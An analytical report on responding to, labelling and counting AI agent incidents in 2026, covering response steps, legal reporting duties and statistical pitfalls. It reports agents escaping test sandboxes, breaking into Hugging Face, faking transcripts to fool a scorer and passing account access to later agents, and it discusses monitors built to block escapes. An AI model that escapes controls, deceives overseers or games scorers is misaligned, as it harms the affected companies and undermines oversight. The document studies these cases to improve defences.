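A company that finds its customer database gone has to act long before anyone can re-run the agent or trace a planted web page. Much of what it should do in the first hours is the same whatever the cause. The label matters more afterwards, when the company decides what to repair, whom to warn and whether to let the agent run again.

### What each cause calls for

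| Cause | What to look for | Main repair | Who else may be at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Every entry point and stolen credential | Expel the intruder, replace credentials, close the route in | Other targets of the same group |
| Manipulation | The planted text and every agent that read it | Secure the agent's inputs and cut its permissions | Anyone whose agents read the same source |
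| Misuse | The user's other sessions | Suspend the user's access | Other systems the user can reach |
| Error | The wrong fact, label or setting | Correct it and add a check before irreversible actions | Teams with the same set-up |
| Misalignment | Similar behaviour in the model's other records | Retrain, restrict or withdraw the model | Everyone who runs the model |

An intrusion usually ends when defenders have removed the intruder and closed every way back in. They can then share indicators, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, so that others can look for the same group. If the company's own agent was misaligned, changing passwords won't solve the problem, because the company will give the new ones to the same agent when work resumes.

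After an agent is manipulated, responders should find the planted text and limit what any future text could make the agent do. In May 2026 CISA and its allied agencies advised organisations not to give agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Following that advice would also limit the damage from an agent that mistook the live server for a test copy.

An error may be fixed by correcting a server name and adding a confirmation step before deletions. Misalignment takes much more work to address because every copy of the model may have the same fault. A company that rents the model can restrict it or switch it off, but usually only the developer can retrain the model, search its other records and warn other customers. If the company files the case as a local error, the developer may never hear about it.

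Responders can also lose time looking for an attacker who doesn't exist. During Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, the response team first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, according to the company. The actual cause was a configuration file that had grown too large for the software that read it. Security Magazine reports that the team misidentified the cause partly because Cloudflare's status page had also gone down.

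### What to do before anyone knows the cause

Five steps would help in every version of the deleted database:

1. Stop the agent, any copies and any scheduled tasks, and suspend the credentials it used.
2. Save its instructions, what it read, its reasoning, its commands and the exact version of the model.
3. Protect the backups, then restore the data by a route the agent can't reach.
4. Tell the people affected what happened, with the cause marked "unknown".
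5. Keep the agent off until somebody has tested the new limits.

Stopping the agent can destroy any part of the record that exists only while it is running, so operators need to save the record continuously. Defenders sometimes watch a human intruder for a while to find every foothold before acting. A company has less reason to wait with its own agent, because it can stop the agent directly and read its logs.

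In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA list similar practices: collect evidence, shut down undesired activity, and verify containment before resuming. They also advise that, before anything goes wrong, developers build ways to terminate agents quickly. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies want executives, once they know the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

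Older procedures may not start until someone has labeled the incident. The incident playbook in CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2023) applies to "confirmed malicious cyber activity", so it does not cover a database deleted for unknown reasons, though an agency could still borrow its steps. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's term) lists updating NIST's own response guidelines among the areas for future work.

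Early communication is useful even when the cause is unknown. Six government agencies published a guide for service providers in September 2026. According to SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms*, the guide addresses vague status pages that leave customers guessing whether they are under attack. If an AI agent deletes data, the company could report the deletion and say that it has stopped the agent but doesn't yet know why the agent acted.

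### Why ordinary coding agents look like intruders

Many responses start with an automatic alert, and the rules behind these alerts often describe what intruders do. A rule might fire when an unfamiliar program reads stored passwords, because intruders do that soon after breaking in. A coding agent that needs a login to test an app may read the same passwords. Coding agents also open command lines and network tunnels, download software packages and run security tools as part of normal work.

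The security company Intezer reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many companies and found that about 73,000, or 0.43 per cent, involved AI tools or agents, according to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026). These alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026. The article uses that figure once for the number of AI-related alerts and once for their share of all alerts. Both can be right only if the total number of alerts barely changed.

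| Intezer's category | Meaning | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Risk | A real exposure without a break-in, such as an agent running with its permission safeguards off | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Attack | A confirmed break-in | 0.02% | 15 |

A team that treated all these alerts as attacks would therefore be wrong thousands of times for each time it was right. It would probably learn to ignore them, and might miss the 4,200 that pointed to a real weakness.

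Intezer sells alert triage, the sorting of alerts like these, so it benefits if companies believe they face a large and growing number of false alarms. It chose the categories, sorted the alerts and warned that teams staffed for today's volume will fall behind within a quarter. The exact percentages are therefore less trustworthy than the general finding, which is still plausible because agents and intruders use computers in some of the same ways.

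Intezer's three categories also don't record who directed the agent. If an agent reads a password store that its task didn't require, the alert looks the same as one from an agent that needed the password. An analyst who sees a company-approved tool and no intruder might close both alerts as noise. To catch the first agent, the analyst would have to compare its actions with its assigned task, which many security alerts don't include.

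### How Anthropic's response changed

Anthropic expanded its response to the break-ins by its models as its diagnosis changed. On 23 July 2026, the day it began reviewing its records, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It took both steps before it published a diagnosis, and they would have been right whatever the cause.

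Anthropic's July label for the incidents influenced its response without fully determining it. On 30 July, when Anthropic thought they were mainly an operational failure, most of its planned repairs concerned the set-up: wider monitoring of test records, better tools for investigators and stricter checks on vendors. But it also promised more training to address how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish its package, and it was already discussing an outside review with METR.

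Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) blamed both operational security and two alignment problems, so the company had begun to change the label before its fuller assessment in September. By then it had built a monitor that, when an agent tries to escape a test, blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation.

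It had also paused higher-risk training exercises for several weeks while it built a similar monitor for them. That monitor needed a different design because a model in training can learn from being caught. If being caught lowers its reward, the model may learn to avoid detection rather than to stay within bounds. Defenders don't face this problem when they block a human attacker's IP address.

Anthropic's new rules for outside testers addressed several causes. Testers must try to break out of their own test environment first, check that each task is solvable, and monitor the agent as it works. They must also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, as the old prompts did. If the connection is open by mistake, an instruction still applies, whereas a claim would be false and could mislead the agent.

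Alongside the September assessment, which attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, Anthropic ran a much wider search. It scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic also examined the training of its models back to the Claude 4 series and added pre-release tests for the behaviours involved. One test gives the model a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

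Some of these measures owe more to the new label than others.

| Measure | Does the misalignment label explain it? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation and blocking | Weakly | The open connection in Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI's report that its agents had broken out of a sealed one |
| Search of 481 million records | Partly | The first search had missed the fourth incident |
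| Better checks on training exercises | Partly | A clean-up that began months before Anthropic found the incidents |
| Pre-release tests for biased reasoning and recklessness | Strongly | The UK AI Security Institute's incident, which showed similar behaviour |

The last row is the best evidence that the label made a difference. If the open connection had been the whole problem, Anthropic would have had little reason to test whether new models reason their way to the false conclusion that real systems are fake. The British incident, in which the internet access was deliberate, also gave Anthropic a reason to run that test.

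Other changes began before Anthropic had discovered any of the incidents. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises for faults. It began a company-wide security effort the same month and reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the reassignment as an ongoing response to the incidents. According to Anthropic's post, the reassignment was part of the April effort, and most teams had finished by early summer.

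Public pressure may have contributed too. In August Anthropic acknowledged growing discussion of whether to slow AI development, and some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination. The pressure and the new diagnosis came within the same few weeks, so we can't use the dates to separate their effects.

Anthropic did not treat misalignment as a reason to withdraw Mythos 5 immediately. On 31 August it was still writing rules for partners who use the model without its cybersecurity safeguards. In September it argued that the behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack, and that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. This is a reasonable case for restricting a model instead of withdrawing it, but it depends on the safeguards being switched on.

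Outsiders who relied on the first label had less reason to examine the model. On 1 September, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, still attributed the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. A company using Claude could read that and conclude that only Anthropic's testers had anything to fix.

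### Which labels create a legal duty?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act lists four kinds of incident:

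- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or removes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The act's threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
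- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

The ordinary versions of the customer database case would trigger none of these, since nobody was hurt and the loss is far below the threshold. The fourth kind, unusually, requires no injury. Whether it applies depends on what the model was doing and why, so whether a developer has to report can depend on the label.

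The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much room that leaves for interpretation. OpenAI's agents tried to fake their own transcripts to fool an automated scorer. A lawyer could argue that the scorer was a form of monitoring and that the test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception. Another lawyer could argue that the agents were only cheating on a test, or that their behaviour didn't materially raise catastrophic risk. The developer has most of the evidence and is the first to decide which interpretation applies.

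The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) puts more weight on harm. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Intent isn't part of the definition, so a serious enough loss could qualify whether the agent was manipulated, mistaken or misaligned.

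As adopted, the EU's AI Act generally allows 15 days to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, with shorter limits for deaths and for critical infrastructure. Companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives those companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes both outsiders stealing a model's weights and a model copying itself out.

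The act also protects evidence of what caused a failure. The provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect later study of the cause. Quickly retraining a misaligned agent might remove both the danger and the best evidence of it. Keeping an unchanged copy of the agent would preserve that evidence.

In the United States, the October guidance recommends that developers coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly, but all of it is voluntary. It covers control incidents, which exclude actions that an adversary directed. When the NSA (2026) announced the guidance, however, it described these incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". An agent that followed instructions on a web page planted by an attacker would fit the NSA's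 description but not the guidance's own definition, so a company could reach opposite conclusions about the same event depending on which text it read.

The guidance is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, so it gives less help to victims. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves them dangerously exposed. A victim in Hugging Face's position would not know at first that it was dealing with a control incident.

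Victims report through a different system, built around attacks. On 9 November 2026 CISA introduced an incident form on which victims indicate whether an event involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. The form also records activity in ATT&CK terms. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, writes that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. CISA expects the form to help it connect related attacks, and it probably will. For someone reporting a company's own agent, "insider threat" would be the closest of those four choices, even if the agent had only made a mistake.

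A rule that went to the White House for review on 1 October would create a wider reporting duty. Critical infrastructure organisations would have 72 hours to report qualifying cyber incidents and 24 hours to report ransom payments. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the duty as falling on organisations that become victims. If an AI company's agent broke into a power company, the power company would report what it saw, but the AI company would hold the facts about the agent's instructions and reasoning.

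Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, wants policymakers to tie incident reporting to the public purposes it serves. Warning other potential victims requires knowing the techniques used and the route into the system, which ATT&CK describes well. Learning whether developers are losing control of their models requires knowing who directed the agent and what it believed, and a form designed for warning victims won't collect that information.

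### What a company gains from its choice of label

These rules give companies different incentives when they label an incident. Under the California act, a developer has less to report if it calls an agent's deception a malfunction. Under the October guidance, a company benefits from calling the event manipulation, because events that result from an adversary's instructions fall outside the category. The EU definition gives a company little reason to argue about intent, though the company may still dispute how serious the harm was or whether its AI caused it.

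The California act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A hurried diagnosis like Anthropic's in July could be an honest mistake.

Lawsuits create the opposite incentive. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The allegation, still untested, concerns what the company should have expected, so the state may not need to prove that the agents intended harm.

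A developer deciding whether to report an incident may find "set-up error" the easiest label to accept, but in a case like this, using it comes close to conceding the state's point. "Misalignment" shifts attention to the model, which helps OpenAI only if it could not have foreseen the behaviour. In June, its staff had traced agents that were scanning its network to the same test, and they let the run continue. A careful incident record would include that decision under any label, so a company facing a lawsuit has a reason to keep the record brief.

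## How does the label change the statistics?

Someone compiling statistics on agent failures could reasonably count the Hugging Face intrusion as one event, about 700 agents or about 17,600 actions. An insurer estimating how often companies suffer intrusions needs to count events, while a developer studying how readily a model joins an attack needs to count agents. Problems start when a table mixes these units or doesn't specify which one it uses.

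### Choosing a unit

Counting agents instead of events can reverse a comparison between developers. Anthropic found four incidents in its own tests, spread over seven single-agent runs because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company four times. When these are added to the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's models account for four of the five events, but OpenAI's models account for 700 of the 707 agents, or 99 per cent.

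Events are hard to count because an analyst has to decide where each one begins and ends. OpenAI treats the July intrusion as one incident, but its agents also broke into a second outside service during the same days. Agents in earlier training runs had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials. On 13 May one searched the site for a missing file, and on 26 May others created a repository there and set up a web proxy. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the July intrusion. The total could be one, two, three or more, depending on whether the analyst counts incidents, victims or separate misuses of Hugging Face accounts.

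The number of actions depends on how finely someone divides the work, even though actions look like a more objective unit. In one passage, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) refers to "tens of thousands" of automated actions and to a log of more than 17,000 events. Most of those actions failed. Fortune quotes an observation that the agent made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result, so a count of destructive commands would include some that destroyed nothing.

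AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, lists 19 unsanctioned actions during a cybersecurity test. AISI's reviewers counted each distinct thing that agents did beyond the scope of the test, and each could involve many commands. The Hugging Face log's count of 17,600 is about 900 times as high, but that ratio doesn't measure how much larger the intrusion was.

AISI warns that the 19 actions it reported "were not separate incidents". They occurred in 10 runs, and most came from one sustained effort by one agent. AISI found no real-world harm from them. A database could therefore record the same test as 19 incidents if it counts actions, 10 if it counts runs, one if it counts tests, or zero if it requires real-world harm.

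### What to divide by

A rate also needs a denominator, and the choice can matter more than the choice of unit.

| Failures counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face | About 1,200 agents on the message board | 58% |
| The same 700 agents | All the agents launched, "tens of thousands" | Under 4% |
| 10 AISI runs with unsanctioned actions | All 122 runs, using seven models | 8% |
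| The 9 of those runs that used Claude Mythos 5 | All 43 Mythos 5 runs | 21% |
| 6 runs found in Anthropic's first search | About 141,000 records | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 runs known after Anthropic's wider search | About 481 million records | 1 in 69 million |

In the first two rows, 58 per cent is the rate among agents that had already found the message board, while the lower rate includes many agents that never found it. Impossible tasks prompted much of the cheating that METR found, so neither rate would predict how agents behave on tasks they can solve.

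The AISI rates have a similar weakness. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Ten affected runs are therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency than ten runs in which agents misbehaved without contact with each other.

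Anthropic's incident rate fell about 2,900-fold between its two searches, even though the company had found another incident in between. The first search covered cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The second included training exercises, tests unrelated to cybersecurity and the logs of subagents, which another agent starts to do part of its work. In most of these added records, Claude had little chance to break into anything, so including them lowered the rate without making the models safer. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which Claude had both a hacking task and an open connection.

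The wider search was still a useful check, since Anthropic found all four known incidents again. But four is a small number to judge by. A search that detected only 70 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

### When a form built for attacks records other failures

Suppose a regulator receives reports of 100 agent failures. 20 happened because an outsider manipulated the agent, 30 because the agent was misaligned, and 50 because of a mistake. The people filing the reports use a form designed for attacks, with a box to tick if the event looks like an attack.

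| Actual cause | Failures | Recorded as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 20 | 18 |
| Misalignment | 30 | 24 |
| Error | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 52 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A misaligned agent that steals passwords to finish its task leaves much the same traces as an intruder, while an agent that deletes the wrong file usually doesn't. The regulator would announce that 52 per cent of agent failures were attacks, although only 18 of those 52, or 35 per cent, involved an attacker. The misaligned agents would outnumber the manipulated ones.

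If the regulator knows how often the form is wrong, it can correct the total. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Two numbers describe the form's accuracy:

- Sensitivity is the share of real attacks that the form records as attacks, here 18 out of 20, or 0.90.
- Specificity is the share of other failures that it correctly leaves out, here 46 out of 80, or 0.575.

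The observed share of attacks is made up of real attacks that people recorded and other failures that they recorded by mistake:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the regulator's figures, the formula gives (0.52 + 0.575 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.575 − 1) = 0.095 / 0.475 = 0.20, which is correct. It recovers only the total, so it can't identify which 34 of the 52 reports were wrong or divide the remaining 80 per cent between misalignment and error.

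### Why the correction needs a checked sample

The regulator can't learn the sensitivity and specificity from the forms alone. Somebody has to take a random sample of failures, including ones that nobody recorded as attacks, and establish their causes using better evidence. If investigators check only the 52 reported attacks, they will find the 34 mistakes but not the two attacks that the form missed. If the regulator threw away the other 48 reports, it wouldn't know that the observed share was 52 per cent.

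The sample also has to be fairly large. Suppose investigators check 40 failures that weren't attacks and find that the form classified 23 correctly, which gives the true specificity of 0.575. In a sample of this size, the count could easily have been 20 or 26 by chance, and the corrected share of attacks would then have been 5 or 31 per cent instead of 20.

A correction can also go out of date if the mix of failures changes. The form recorded 80 per cent of the misaligned agents as attacks, but only 20 per cent of the errors. If a year later there were again 100 failures and 20 manipulated agents, but now 50 cases of misalignment and 30 of error, the same form would record 18 + 40 + 6 = 64 attacks. Headlines could report a 23 per cent rise in attacks on AI agents even though the number of manipulated agents hadn't changed.

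Last year's correction would make this worse. Using the old specificity, the regulator would estimate that 45 per cent of failures were attacks, more than double the true share. It would need a new checked sample, because specificity depends on the mix of failures that aren't attacks. With 20 manipulated agents among the 100 failures, the form could record anything from 34 attacks, if the other 80 failures were all errors, to 82, if they were all caused by misalignment. The recorded number could therefore change within that range even if the number of real attacks stayed at 20.

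### What a kappa of 0.52 means

Coders can also disagree with one another. Imagine that two people independently classify the 100 failures, each assigns 20 to manipulation, 30 to misalignment and 50 to error, and they give the same label to 70 cases. That sounds like fairly good agreement, but some of it would happen by chance. If each had dealt out labels at random in those proportions, they would have matched on about 38 cases:

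0.20² + 0.30² + 0.50² = 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.38.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved. Their agreement exceeded chance by 0.70 − 0.38 = 0.32, and perfect agreement would have exceeded it by 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Kappa is therefore 0.32 / 0.62, or about 0.52.

Both coders would publish identical totals, which could completely hide their disagreement. Suppose they agree on every manipulated agent, and all 30 of their disagreements are between misalignment and error. Each reports 30 misaligned agents, but only 15 agents are on both lists. In this example, the manipulation count is reliable, but either list of misaligned agents would be a poor basis for deciding which models to retrain. A single kappa for the whole scheme doesn't distinguish this case from one where the disagreements are spread evenly across the labels, so it helps to publish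 the full table of who chose which label.

Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If each coder puts 2 per cent of cases under manipulation, 3 per cent under misalignment and 95 per cent under error, they would agree on about 90 per cent of cases by chance. Coders who agree on 92 per cent then have a kappa of only about 0.17. When a cause such as misalignment is rare, two coders can agree on nearly every case and still disagree about most of the misaligned agents.

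### Cases that never enter the table

Correcting the labels does not add unrecorded failures to the statistics. ATT&CK covers adversaries, so a count of its campaign pages will include only attacks, however often agents delete databases by mistake.

Databases built from news reports include more kinds of failure, but journalists prefer striking ones. If the press covered half of the manipulated agents in the original 100 failures, 40 per cent of the misaligned ones and 4 per cent of the errors, a database would receive 10, 12 and 2 reports respectively. Even if its editors labelled every report correctly, the share of errors would fall from 50 per cent of failures to about 8 per cent of reports, and the share of misalignment would rise from 30 to 50 per cent.

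The bias can run the other way when companies decide what to disclose, since a dull set-up error is easier to admit than a model that breaks known limits. The statistics also leave out incidents that nobody detects. AISI's security team noticed its incident because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that did something harmful over an ordinary connection might not have triggered an alert. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, so its count of 10 affected runs is much more complete than a count of news stories.

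The statistics also depend on whether incidents are dated by when they happened or when they were discovered. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, but the company found it in August. A chart by discovery date would put it in the summer, alongside the OpenAI and AISI incidents, and make the mid-year rise look steeper. New reporting rules can have the same effect. If CISA receives more reports after introducing its new form in November 2026, some of the increase may come from the form.

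### When the categories change

On 28 April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in version 19. This change also disrupts comparisons with earlier counts. Defense Evasion had covered both hiding from security software and switching it off, as CISA's copy of the definition shows. MITRE now limits Stealth to concealment "without modifying security controls" and puts direct interference with those controls under Defense Impairment.

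Stealth kept the code TA0005, which had meant Defense Evasion, while Defense Impairment has the new code TA0112. Reusing the old code makes it harder to compare years. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* warns customers that each security alert stores its own copy of the code. Updating a detection rule changes only future alerts, so a search for TA0005 can return old alerts about Defense Evasion and new ones about Stealth as if they were the same tactic.

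Suppose a company had 100 Defense Evasion alerts in March and the same activity in May. Under the new scheme, 60 of the May alerts belong only to Stealth, 25 only to Defense Impairment and 10 to both. The remaining 5 belong to other tactics, because MITRE also moved a few techniques to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation.

| How the company counts in May | Alerts | Apparent change since March |
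|---|---|---|
| TA0005 alone | 70 | −30% |
| TA0005 plus TA0112, added together | 105 | +5% |
| Either code, counting each alert once | 95 | −5% |

None of these changes reflects a real change in behavior, as D3 Security points out in *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*: "No adversary changed their behavior on April 28."

MITRE published a crosswalk, a table that matches old codes to new ones, and according to D3 Security most technique codes stayed the same. A company that recorded techniques can therefore convert much of its past data, but one that recorded only tactics can't. Some techniques are harder to convert, such as exploiting software flaws to evade defences, where two entries now replace the old one, one for hiding and one for breaking security tools. D3 Security advises users to choose between them based on the adversary's goal, which the original analyst may not have known.

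New entries also create false trends. Version 19 added techniques for querying public AI services and for generating content, including with AI. Analysts could not use those codes before April, so a chart of them starts at zero even though attackers had been doing both for years. The catalogue also keeps growing. Its Enterprise part went from 222 techniques in version 19 to 227 in version 20, according to MITRE's October figures. If a later study finds that attackers use more techniques than before, part of the increase may come from the larger catalogue. Researchers can avoid this by coding both periods with the same version.

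### What a survey means by "linked"

Surveys can capture failures that never appear in the news, but their results depend on how respondents understand the question. The security company Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 95 per cent of the companies had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the previous 12 months.

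"Linked" could mean that an agent caused the incident, that an employee used one to steal files, or that one was merely running on the affected account. The phrase "other autonomous system" covers still more incidents. In the survey, 78 per cent of respondents included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. If both percentages cover all 600 companies, at least 17 per cent reported an AI-linked insider incident without counting agents as insiders. These respondents may have been thinking of incidents in which the insider was a person.

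In the same survey, AI or autonomous systems accounted for an average of 28 per cent of incidents among the 587 companies with any insider incident. This is compatible with the higher figure because large companies have many incidents. If a company has nine in a year and each has a 28 per cent chance of involving AI, its chance of having at least one such incident is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.72⁹). With 18 incidents, it would be 99.7 per cent. A measure this close to 100 per cent can hardly rise, so it would be almost useless for tracking whether the problem is getting worse.

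The 28 per cent figure is more informative, but it comes from categories that mix intent with type of actor. Trellix divided human incidents into careless ones (43 per cent) and deliberate ones (29 per cent), then put all AI incidents into a third group. If an employee carelessly gives an agent too much access and it deletes a database, the incident could go into either the careless group or the AI group. The AI group also combines manipulated, misaligned and mistaken agents. Many respondents may have been guessing, since 63 per cent said they couldn't see well enough how employees used AI tools. Pogorelec rightly points out that the 95 per cent figure doesn't show how many incidents were serious.

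### Which published trends survive

The sharp rise in AI-related security alerts in early 2026 is a valid measure of analysts' workload. Nearly all of those alerts concerned legitimate activity, so the rise is not evidence that agents were failing more often.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's finding that people account for a growing share of reported incidents is also fairly credible, because general growth in AI news affects a share less than a total. The share would still rise if journalists became especially interested in deepfakes. The rise in "intentional" incidents probably reflects deception by people, so it is not evidence of more misaligned agents.

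The apparent surge in serious agent incidents in the summer of 2026 is harder to interpret. The incidents happened, and they show that several recent models can break into real systems without anyone asking them to. But developers were also searching their records much more thoroughly than before, and one of the incidents dated from January. The known cases are a minimum, and much of the monthly increase may be due to the additional searching.

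Comparisons between models on the same test avoid most of these problems, because the unit, the denominator and the grading stay fixed. In the simulated replication where Mythos 5 did severe harm in about 80 per cent of runs, Anthropic measured roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If the graders treated all three models alike, miscoding could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

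The test could still exaggerate the newer models' improvement, because Anthropic built it around a situation in which Mythos 5 was already known to have behaved badly. Anthropic partly addresses this by reporting that Mythos 5 was also the most willing to cross limits in its other tests, including one inspired by the Hugging Face intrusion. The newer models seem less reckless in simulations, but the 30 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often they would attack a real company.
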